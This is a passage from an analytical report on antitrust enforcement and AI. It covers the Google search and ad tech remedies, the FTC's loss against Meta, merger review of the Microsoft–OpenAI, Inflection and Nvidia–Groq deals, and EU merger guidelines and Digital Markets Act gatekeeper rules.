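Mehta wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case". AI chatbots had hardly come up at the 2023 liability trial. By the 2025 remedies hearing, they were a central subject, and an Apple executive testified that AI companies might threaten Google more in the coming years than existing search engines did.

Because well-funded AI companies had become rivals to Google, Mehta extended the remedies to them so that Google could not repeat its methods against them. He was also more willing to let Google keep paying for defaults, because AI companies had more money to bid against it than other search engines did. He said he would reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover. He gave causation as his reason for refusing to order the sale of Chrome, but the new rivals also made him more cautious about drastic remedies in general.

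Some of the companies that could benefit are leading AI developers. OpenAI could qualify for Google's data if it met the conditions, and one of its executives had testified that it would be interested in buying Chrome. A stronger OpenAI would be good for competition in search but would do less to reduce the concentration of AI capability, because the remedy takes an advantage from one of the strongest developers and may give it to another.

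### The appeals in the search case

Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports Google's claim that it won "fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla chose the search engine that gave their users the best experience. The Department of Justice replies that Google would not have paid $26 billion a year for defaults if its rivals had no chance of winning them. The payments are a good reason to think the defaults mattered, though they do not show how many users Google would have lost without them.

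Google also argues that Mehta should have worked out how much its rivals would have gained without the contracts, and then restored only that much. The Justice Department says the 2001 Microsoft decision rejected such a test because nobody could reconstruct what would have happened. The Department also points out that Google endorsed the sliding scale in September 2025, while fighting a break-up in the advertising case.

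If Google wins this argument, remedies against AI developers will become harder to get. A judge would have to estimate how good a rival's models would have been if the rival had not lost customers or chips to an illegal contract. That estimate would be close to guesswork, because a model's quality also depends on research ideas.

The government's cross-appeal asks only for the ban on payments and does not challenge the decision on Chrome, so Google will keep the browser even if the government wins in full. The Department relies on *du Pont*, a 1961 Supreme Court decision that ranked the aims of an antitrust remedy. A judge must first find a remedy that restores competition, and may consider harm to the public and to private property only when choosing among remedies that would work. Mehta accepted that a payment ban could stimulate competition, but he refused it because it might hurt phone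 makers and browser companies, with effects on other markets that he could not predict with any certainty. On the Department's reading of *du Pont*, he considered those effects too early.

The states also support the ban. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, they warn that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) similarly points out that Mehta condemned the payments in his first opinion but left them in place in his second.

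The D.C. Circuit had not scheduled oral argument when the Department filed its brief on 21 October 2026. The two sides had jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision will therefore probably come in 2027, more than six years after the government sued. Meanwhile, Google and the government disagree about how to carry out the existing order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that enforcers want measures beyond what Mehta had in mind.

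### The ad tech case

The second case looked better suited to a break-up. When someone opens a news site, software sells the advertising spaces on the page in a fraction of a second. The site's ad server offers each space to exchanges, which hold auctions among advertisers. Google owns the leading ad server, DFP, the leading exchange, AdX, and popular tools that advertisers use to bid, so it works for both the seller and the buyer and also runs the auction.

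The Biden administration and eight states sued Google in January 2023. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two products together. Publishers needed the advertisers on AdX, Google's exchange, and Google made them use DFP, its ad server, to get full access to those advertisers. Google also wrote auction rules that favoured itself. One, known as Last Look, let AdX see the best competing bid before making its own.

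Mehta had found that Google did not use Chrome to impose its illegal restrictions, but in the case before Brinkema, Google had used AdX and DFP to do so. The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and publish the code that decides DFP's auctions, and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. Google had also acquired much of this business by buying the advertising company DoubleClick in 2008, so the court would not have been dividing a company that had grown entirely from within.

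On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema issued a two-page order rejecting all the divestitures the DOJ had sought (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). In her full opinion, released two weeks later, she called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*).

#### Her reasons

The fullest account of Brinkema's reasoning is by a critic, Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Brinkema thought a break-up would be too complex, and that rules on data sharing and interoperability would achieve the same result. Google estimates that AdX handles about 55 million requests a second, and a failed transfer could have cut off income that websites depend on. She also accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestiture in tying cases.

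The government replied that Google could not be trusted to follow rules, because it had repeatedly replaced abandoned policies with new ones that had the same effect and had broken remedies imposed by competition authorities abroad. The Department of Justice also warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect, as ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports. Brinkema answered that a structural remedy is not meant to ensure that a monopolist has no incentive to break the law again. But removing that incentive was the government's best argument for a break-up, since a company that no longer owns an exchange has no reason to favour it.

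She also criticised the government for not having found a buyer. Interested companies had testified, but they would not commit to buying AdX before examining its accounts and technology. This criticism seems unfair, because buyers can seldom inspect a business that closely until its owner has agreed to sell or a court has ordered a sale. The lack of a committed buyer would be a more serious problem when selling part of an AI developer, because key researchers could leave before the sale.

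Delay may have mattered as much as any of this. During closing arguments, Brinkema observed that behavioural remedies could take effect during an appeal but that divestiture probably could not, according to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire*. According to Google's brief, the government's lead economist agreed, when questioned by the judge, that divestiture would be unnecessary if the court designed behavioural remedies well and enforced them. That condition is demanding, but the admission damaged the government's case for the harsher remedy.

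In this case, Brinkema thought AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of advertising on the open web, although she accepted that it had affected this market less than it had affected search. People who get their answers from a chatbot have less reason to visit the websites that sell the advertising space.

#### Her order

Google must let DFP work with competing exchanges on the same terms as AdX, and must share real-time auction data with them. Publishers will no longer need AdX to reach the advertisers who use AdWords, Google's most popular ad-buying tool. Google may not use AdWords to steer bids to its own exchange and server unless that serves the goals the advertiser has set. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance.

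The order lasts six years, as Google proposed, instead of the fifteen the government wanted. It does not impose data-sharing or interoperability duties on DV360, the buying tool that large advertisers use. Brinkema also rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation, which Montoya considers a serious loss.

The Department praised the order but did not rule out appealing the court's refusal to break Google up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. By October, publishers suing Google separately were arguing that Google's appeal should not delay their trial, Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports.

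### FTC v. Meta

The FTC's case against Meta did not reach the remedy stage. The FTC sued in December 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, both of which it had allowed. To win, it had to show that Meta still had a monopoly.

The FTC defined the relevant market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. It counted Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a very small network called MeWe, but not TikTok or YouTube. Under that definition, Meta had an overwhelming share.

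Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's definition of Meta's market on 18 November 2025. Americans spent only about 17 percent of their time on Facebook, and about 7 percent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos and other posts from strangers, which they could also find on TikTok and YouTube. When TikTok was briefly unavailable in the US in January 2025, many of its users turned to Meta's apps. Boasberg concluded that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube, and that its share of this wider market was too small for a monopoly.

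Meta's apps changed a lot during the five years of litigation, partly because Meta copied TikTok. The FTC might have had a better case at a trial in 2021. The agency has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the D.C. Circuit not to revive the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* describes the two federal agencies as "0-3" in their attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. Meta won because the FTC could not prove a monopoly, so that case doesn't show how Boasberg would have treated a proven one. The other two cases, both against Google, reached the remedy stage, and both judges refused a break-up. Those are only two decisions, but Brinkema's ad tech case had most of the grounds for a break-up that the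 search case lacked.

### Did the judges leave the advantage in place?

Vaheesan thinks both judges understood what Google had done wrong but refused to take away the means it had used. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and supported the government in both cases. He points out that the Supreme Court in *du Pont* called divestiture drastic but the "most effective" of antitrust remedies, and ruled that hardship to the defendant is no reason to refuse effective relief. He adds that Apple and Samsung are rich enough to manage without Google's payments.

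*du Pont* is an imperfect precedent for breaking up Google. The violation there was one company's ownership of a large block of another's stock, so selling the stock ended it. Google's violations were contracts, ties and auction rules, which a judge can prohibit without making Google sell anything. The Department of Justice argues that *du Pont* applies to every government antitrust case, but even if it does, a court would still have to decide whether a divestiture is necessary.

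The judges' defenders say that new competitors had made a break-up unnecessary. This is fairly convincing for search. Many people now ask ChatGPT questions they would once have typed into Google, and OpenAI reached them without owning a browser nearly as widely used as Chrome. But the argument does not justify letting Google keep paying for default placement. Google could outbid an AI company for the best position on a phone, as it outbid Bing, and it now has a strong AI model of its own to put there.

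The argument is much weaker for advertising. Chatbots may take readers away from news sites, but they do not give those sites another exchange for selling ad space. The monopoly persists even if the market shrinks, and the remaining publishers may be less able to resist it.

The stock market gives the critics some support. In the year after Mehta's decision, the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 45 percent, or $1.3 trillion, according to ABC News. Investors did not expect the remedies to do much damage. But Google's success in AI also raised the share price, so the increase does not measure how much the company gained by avoiding a break-up.

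### From complaint to remedy

| Case | Complaint | Decision on liability | Decision on remedy | Months from complaint to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | June 2000 | 25 |
| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024 | September 2025 | 59 |
| Google ad tech | January 2023 | April 2025 | September 2026 | 44 |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 (FTC lost) | None | None |

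These times do not include appeals. The Microsoft case was the fastest, but Jackson saved time by skipping the remedy hearing, which helped get his order overturned. Mehta held a separate hearing and wrote 223 pages on the remedy alone, and Google has still appealed. AdExchanger's *Google Won't Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business* reports that even some of Google's advertising competitors thought litigation over a forced sale would have taken years.

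The search case began two years before ChatGPT was released. METR's longest time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025, a month before Brinkema found Google liable, to 27 hours in November 2026, two months after she ruled on the remedy. If a court had set a limit on capability when it found a violation, it would have had to revise that limit several times before deciding on a remedy.

The market leader can change even faster. If the government had sued OpenAI at the end of 2025, when it still earned more than Anthropic, and the case had taken as long as the Google search case, a remedy would arrive in November 2030. But OpenAI had lost that lead by the summer of 2026, long before any trial could have started. Like the FTC in its case against Meta, the government would have had to prove a present monopoly with evidence from a market that no longer existed.

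## Merger review of the Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection deals

The FTC sued to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp eight and six years after the deals closed, and by the time of the trial the market had changed too much for the agency to win. Merger review is supposed to prevent that situation because it is the one antitrust tool that acts before two firms combine. The agency has to predict harm, but it does not have to break up a company. However, agencies can review only deals that legally count as mergers, and several of the most important AI deals since 2019 were investments, licences or mass hirings.

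### Which deals an agency can review

In the US, companies must notify both agencies if the buyer will hold more than a set value of the target's shares or assets. The basic threshold has been $133.9 million since February 2026. The companies must then wait 30 days. In a few percent of cases, an agency demands more documents, and the companies must wait until 30 days after supplying them. An agency that still objects must sue. The FTC used to take some merger cases to its own administrative judges, but it now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

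Whether a deal is subject to merger review depends largely on whether it counts as an acquisition. Buying shares, factories or an exclusive patent licence counts, but taking a non-exclusive licence or hiring someone does not. An investor in a limited liability company has to file for review only if the stake carries a right to at least half of the profits, or at least half of the assets if the company closes.

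Under its main test, the European Commission can review a merger if the companies have more than €5 billion of worldwide turnover between them and at least two each have more than €250 million in the EU. A young AI developer can be worth billions with almost no turnover, so its acquisition may fall below these thresholds.

In the UK, companies do not have to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a merger, but the CMA can investigate a deal for up to four months after it completes or becomes public, whichever is later. The CMA has jurisdiction if the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million, or if the deal raises the companies' combined share of some product in the UK to 25 percent or more. It has considerable freedom to choose the product and how to measure the share. Since 2025 it has also been able to review very large firms' purchases of companies that do not compete with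 them.

### The test and the presumptions

An agency with jurisdiction asks whether the deal is likely to substantially lessen competition. It compares the market after the merger with the market that would probably exist without it, which lawyers call the counterfactual. A merger can harm competition by removing a rival that customers might have switched to, or by giving the merged firm control of something its remaining rivals need.

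For mergers between rivals, the US agencies start from the HHI and market-share presumption in their 2023 guidelines. The presumption's 30 percent share threshold comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision that blocked a merger between two Philadelphia banks.

The agencies have not replaced the 2023 guidelines. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) called them a major departure from earlier versions. The HHI thresholds are their most traditional part, and Steptoe's *The New Merger Guidelines* points out that the first two courts to examine the guidelines concentrated on those thresholds.

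Merger review can stop deals without a lawsuit. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) observes that companies may never propose a deal if they expect a long and expensive investigation. The number of mergers that agencies block therefore understates how many they prevent. Companies can also look for a kind of deal that needs no review.

### Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

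Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, more in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. By late 2024 the total was over $13 billion. In return Microsoft received a capped share of profits, an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its computing power, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft did not have a seat on OpenAI's board.

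UK law recognises three levels of control, and moving up a level counts as a new merger. An investor with material influence can affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. An investor with de facto control can decide the policy. An investor with legal control has a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes.

Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA could have reviewed that first investment but chose not to, because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. By the time OpenAI was a leading developer, the deadline for reviewing the investment had long passed. The CMA could therefore intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

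Events in November 2023 suggested that Microsoft might have influence over OpenAI, even though it had no seat on the board. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning Microsoft. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him, and it then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would leave. Microsoft had helped to reverse one of the board's most important decisions.

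The CMA began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023. It worried that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud providers and software companies. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence. It later described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position, though the published decision redacts most of the details.

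While the CMA was investigating, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contracts. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing power, except for the service that sells outside developers access to OpenAI's models. It kept a right of first refusal on other new capacity. It also let OpenAI build capacity with others, which made possible the Stargate data centre project and its initial $100 billion investment.

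The CMA gave particular weight to these changes, which made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. On 5 March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control, so there was no merger to review. It added that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. The European Commission had also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control.

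The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the government, which wanted regulators to promote growth, had "defanged" the CMA, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*. Political pressure may have played a part, but the legal reasoning is plausible, since by 2025 OpenAI was raising billions from other investors and had a partnership with Apple. The timing is harder to defend. The CMA spent 15 months on the case and formally launched the inquiry only one day before the decision, according to its timeline, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). If it had decided in early 2024, when Microsoft still had exclusivity and Altman's return was recent, it might have reached a different decision.

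A finding of control would have led only to a review of how that control affected competition. Microsoft's money and supercomputers had helped OpenAI train the leading models of the time. This was the partnership's most important effect on AI capability, and competition law generally treats it as a benefit.

### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

The FTC used its power to demand documents to examine the same kind of arrangement. In January 2025 its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares of equity or revenue, some rights to be consulted, and some exclusivity. The developers had promised to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

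The staff saw three risks to competition. The deals could leave other developers short of chips and engineers, make it costly for OpenAI or Anthropic to change cloud provider, and give the cloud companies technical and commercial information that their competitors could not get. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

In 2024, the UK's CMA looked at Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google and found that it could review neither. Anthropic's UK turnover was too small for the Amazon deal to qualify, and Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

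US companies also lack official guidance on how far they may cooperate with competitors, because the agencies withdrew their guidelines at the end of the Biden administration. In February 2026 the agencies asked for views on a replacement, including on joint licences and data sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

### Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff

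Inflection was an AI developer founded in 2022, with its own models and a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several Inflection employees, including two founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It had hired almost the whole team. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. According to press reports, the two payments totalled about $650 million. Inflection kept its name, its chatbot and ownership of its technology.

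In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA had to decide whether the hiring was a merger. UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control, and an enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business. Microsoft argued that it had bought only the ingredients of a business. It said that each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, that no minimum number had to join, and that the licence only protected them from being sued for using what they knew.

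The CMA relied on a 2015 UK Supreme Court judgment about SeaFrance, a ferry company whose ships and former crews Eurotunnel had taken over. Under that judgment, a buyer acquires an enterprise if it gets more than it could have got by buying equipment and hiring workers separately, and if the extra value comes from the way the assets previously worked together.

In the CMA's view, Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, amounted to acquiring a business. The team had existing projects, shared knowledge and established ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The CMA considered the team to be the core of the business because AI technology goes out of date quickly without people to develop it. It thought the team and its know-how would have counted as a business even without the licence. Microsoft had also agreed to lend some of its new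 employees back to Inflection for a time to help their replacements.

#### Why the CMA cleared it

The CMA then had to show that Microsoft and Inflection had a combined share of at least 25 percent of some product. It counted UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and treated ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. The combined share was above 25 percent, with Inflection contributing between 0 and 5 percentage points. ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot, so Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, which nobody had reviewed in 2019, probably gave the CMA jurisdiction in 2024.

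The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 without an in-depth inquiry, because it found little risk to competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and had failed to keep or add many. Its speciality was emotional intelligence, which competitors could copy if customers began to want it. Inflection had also started to offer its models to businesses, but no potential customer who had tried them named a feature that made them more attractive than established alternatives.

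But the CMA also found that Pi was broadly comparable with many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy. Inflection had worked with Nvidia and a cloud company on what it called one of the largest computing clusters in the world. Microsoft had acquired a team able to build competitive models, along with access to computing clusters, but this did not count against the deal because the team had not found customers. A regulator concerned with capability would instead have given little weight to Pi's web traffic and a lot to how many teams in the world could train such a model.

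The US presumption could have produced a different starting point, though for an odd reason. If Microsoft and OpenAI had 80 percent of visits and Inflection had 0.7 percent, the deal would raise the HHI by

2 × 80 × 0.7 = 112

which is above the 100-point threshold. These shares are invented, but they show that a dominant firm triggers the presumption by buying even a very small rival. An equally capable team that had not yet released a product would have a share of zero and add nothing.

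### How the European Commission lost the case

Inflection's turnover was far below the EU's thresholds, but Article 22 of the Merger Regulation lets national authorities ask the Commission to review a deal below those thresholds if it threatens competition in their countries. In 2021 the Commission began accepting such requests from countries that could not review the deal under their own laws.

The Commission used this policy against Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines. Illumina bought Grail, a developer of cancer blood tests with no sales in the EU, and the Commission prohibited the purchase in 2022. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction, because a country cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review.

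Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to examine Microsoft and Inflection. They withdrew their requests after the judgment, and on 18 September the Commission closed the matter, although it had already concluded that the deal was a merger in substance. Germany's competition authority reached the same view that November but could not act either, because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany.

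The judgment, which meant the Commission could not review the deal, came one day before the CMA found the deal harmless and cleared it. The Commission can still accept referrals from countries whose own laws let them call in small deals for review. Italy used such a power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, and the Commission cleared the purchase in December 2024. Whether the Commission can review a small deal therefore depends on which national laws cover it.

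### Nvidia, Arm and Groq

Nvidia's two best-known deals show what changing a deal's form can achieve. In September 2020 it agreed to buy the British company Arm for $40 billion. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to most of the world's chip makers, including Nvidia's competitors. The two firms barely competed, so the HHI was of little use. The FTC objected that Nvidia could withhold designs from its rivals or learn their plans from the confidential information they gave to Arm.

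The FTC sued in December 2021, while the CMA and the European Commission were conducting in-depth investigations. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, about 17 months after announcing it and before any court had ruled. Nvidia had to wait for permission throughout, and the delay itself put pressure on the companies.

Groq is a start-up that makes chips for running trained AI models quickly. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, and Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its chief operating officer moved to Nvidia. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the price at $17 billion, while other reports give $20 billion. Groq had been worth about $7 billion. Groq's cloud service still operates.

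The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). It opened the investigation soon after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, according to *规避反垄断审查？* (许), a Chinese article based on New York Times reporting. The Department could seek a fine but probably won't ask Nvidia to undo the deal, and it may find nothing wrong. Nvidia presents the agreement as a success for American innovation.

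The Department has a legal basis for challenging the deal's structure, because US filing rules let the agencies disregard a device that companies use to avoid notification and apply the rules to the substance of the deal. To win, though, the government would have to show that the purpose was to avoid notification. Nvidia can argue that it wanted the technology and the engineers and had no use for Groq's cloud business.

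The penalty is also small. A company that fails to file can be fined about $53,000 a day. From late December 2025 to the reports of the investigation in September 2026 is about 260 days:

260 × $53,000 ≈ $13.8 million

Such a fine is less than a tenth of one percent of the $17 billion price, a minor cost for a company in a hurry. By August 2026 Nvidia had announced full production of a system called Groq 3 LPX, according to a headline beside 许's article. Nvidia had brought a product with Groq's name to market in about half the time it spent waiting to acquire Arm.

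#### What agencies did in 2026

Licence-and-hire deals have become common. Amazon made one with Adept in 2024, and Google made one with Character.AI in 2024 and another with the coding company Windsurf in 2025. Some of the start-ups lost nearly all their staff, while others, like Groq, carried on. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency had begun to examine whether companies were designing such deals to escape review. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate several of the deals, which they called mergers in all but name.

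None of this seems to have discouraged Nvidia. According to another headline on the same Chinese site, in August 2026 it was planning to pay $6 billion to license models from the AI developer Poolside, invest another $1 billion and take on more than a hundred employees.

Nvidia has also tried an ordinary purchase, agreeing to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open-weight models publish them. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes an inquiry into whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. This resembles the concern about Arm. If Nvidia owned the site, it could make models that run best on its own chips easier to find. But the site holds other people's models, so buying it would add far less to Nvidia's own capability than hiring Groq's engineers did.

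An even larger deal attracted less attention from competition agencies. SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, at a price that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, and they sold different products, so the merger removed no competitor. But it gave xAI access to the income from SpaceX's rocket and satellite business, which could pay for many chips.

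### The efficiency defence

Merging companies often argue that their deal will lower costs or improve products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of horizontal mergers* (2004) accepted that such benefits, which lawyers call efficiencies, could offset harm to consumers. But the companies had to satisfy three conditions:

- The benefits must be verifiable, so that the Commission can be reasonably certain they will occur and be large enough.
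- They must be specific to the merger, meaning that the companies could not get them in some less harmful way, such as a licence or a joint venture.
- They must reach consumers, normally the same ones whom the merger would otherwise harm.

Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness* reports that the Commission has never approved a merger on efficiencies alone. Mobile phone companies, for example, have repeatedly told the Commission that a merger would let them combine their networks. It answered that they could share a network without merging, even where they had no plans to do so. The Commission also tended to accept only benefits that would arrive within three or four years, and it gave little weight to savings in fixed costs, which are less likely to lower prices than savings on each unit.

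The efficiency defence is stronger than this record suggests. The Commission approves most mergers early, before companies need to prove a benefit. Over the past ten years it cleared 95 percent of cases without conditions, according to The Brussels Times. Companies need the defence only in the few cases where the Commission has found serious harm, and those mergers are the hardest to justify.

American courts have also been reluctant to accept efficiencies as a defense of a merger. In 1967 the Supreme Court said that possible economies could not justify an illegal merger. Lower courts have since been willing to consider such economies, but they seldom decide a case. The argument partly succeeded in 2020, when a judge allowed T-Mobile to buy Sprint, reducing the number of national mobile carriers in the US from four to three. He credited the companies' claims about a better network, but he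 also had other reasons, including Sprint's weakness as a competitor.

#### An AI merger under the three conditions

Suppose two developers with equal computing power want to merge to train a better model. Doubling the compute would cut the model's loss by about 3.4 percent, according to the scaling relation used earlier. The developers could support this forecast with their own past results, but it would be harder to verify how much customers would gain from the lower loss.

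The two developers would struggle most to show that the benefit required a merger. If each developer's compute doubles every seven months, each will have as much in seven months as the two have together today. The merger would therefore bring the better model forward by only seven months, unless the merged company also grew faster. An investigation as long as the one into Arm would last 17 months. By then, each developer would have more than five times its original compute and would long since have trained the model they had promised. They might also be able to rent the extra chips in the meantime.

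The last condition depends on the remaining competition. If several other developers have comparable models, the merged company will have to offer its better model at a competitive price, but if the merger leaves it far ahead, it can keep much of the gain.

#### Europe's new guidelines

The Commission's merger guidelines of 7 December 2026 give companies more room to argue for the benefits of size. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that the guidelines cover benefits to innovation and investment that take longer to appear. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she wanted European firms to reach the scale of "global champions". Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had argued in a report on competitiveness that the EU needed companies big enough to compete with American and Chinese ones.

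The Commission's draft, published in April 2026, invited companies to present a "theory of benefit" from the start, alongside the Commission's theory of harm. Companies would have to show that the benefits were more likely than not, the same standard the Commission must meet. But they would still have to meet all three conditions. Wolters Kluwer objects that this remains harder than proving harm, which the Commission may do on the evidence as a whole.

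That objection is only partly right, because testing the conditions separately can help the companies as well as hurt them. If three independent conditions each have a 60 percent chance of being true, the claim passes because each is more likely than not, although the chance that all three are true is only 22 percent (0.6³). If the chances are 95, 95 and 45 percent, the claim fails, although the chance that all three are true is 41 percent.

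Even in the draft, the argument from scale has limits. According to the law firm De Brauw (2026), the draft's position is that the more market power a merger creates, the less likely the benefits of scale are to outweigh the harm. This is unfavourable to the leading AI developers and more favourable to smaller European ones that want to catch up.

The new guidelines also contain an "Innovation Shield" for harmless deals involving research projects and start-ups. According to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, the draft shield covered companies with overlapping research if their combined market share was below 40 percent and at least three independent firms had comparable projects. Parts of it did not apply to the largest firm in a market or to the big platforms that the EU regulates as gatekeepers, an exclusion that Freshfields (2026) objected to.

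The requirement of three comparable research projects comes closer to measuring capability than the HHI does, because it counts the other teams that could produce a similar invention, whether or not they have customers. The Commission could apply the same idea to AI by counting the developers able to train a model of about the same strength. In the draft, though, the count only helped to identify safe deals, so a merger that left two such developers would lose that protection but would not become unlawful for that reason.

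The guidelines do not change which deals the Commission may review, so a future deal like the one with Inflection could still fall outside its jurisdiction.

### Growth without a merger

The Inflection decision also shows the limit of any merger authority's powers. The CMA explained that merger control should not apply to a firm that buys equipment and hires employees on the open market, because that is organic growth. Microsoft came under review because it took almost all of its new team from one company. If it had recruited as many equally good researchers from dozens of employers, it would have faced no review, though the team might have needed longer to become productive.

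In the summer of 2025, Meta similarly recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other developers for its new Superintelligence Labs, with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. It also bought a 49 percent non-voting stake in the data company Scale AI that summer and hired its chief executive, but it recruited the individual researchers through ordinary job offers, which required no deal with their former employers.

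Computing power is even easier to accumulate. Merger review, like the ceilings on bank acquisitions, does not apply when a firm expands by itself, as a developer does when it rents chips or builds a data centre. OpenAI has signed computing contracts worth an estimated $730 billion, about 18 times the price Nvidia had agreed to pay for Arm.

Regulators kept Nvidia from buying Arm, which probably protected other chip makers' access to Arm's designs. But Nvidia's value still grew from about $300 billion when it announced the deal to $5.4 trillion in September 2026, mostly because it sold chips it had designed itself.

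## Interoperability mandates under the EU Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, covers firms that become powerful by growing on their own. It imposes the same duties on the largest online platforms. Some of these duties are interoperability mandates, which require a firm to let rivals' products connect to its system or use its data on set terms. In July 2026 the European Commission applied two of these mandates to AI.

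### How a firm becomes a gatekeeper

The DMA covers ten kinds of online service, including search engines, operating systems, messaging apps, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The law presumes that a firm is a "gatekeeper" for such a service if it meets three conditions:

- The firm had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the service in at least three EU countries.
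- The service had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and 10,000 business users a year.
- The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A firm can rebut the presumption. In 2024 the Commission accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing were not important gateways, although both had enough users. Meta challenged its designation in court, and in June 2026 the EU's General Court annulled it only for Facebook's Marketplace, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* (2026). The Commission can also designate a firm below the thresholds after investigating it.

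Gatekeepers have six months to comply. The Commission does not have to define a market or show that anyone suffered harm. Under the law's preamble, it should also disregard efficiency arguments when it designates a firm, whereas a US court would have to weigh them in a monopolisation case.

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper that breaks the rules up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for a repeat offence. After three violations in eight years, it can order the gatekeeper to sell part of its business or stop buying certain companies. Actual fines have been much smaller. The first two, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple, about 0.14 percent of its annual turnover, and €200 million for Meta.

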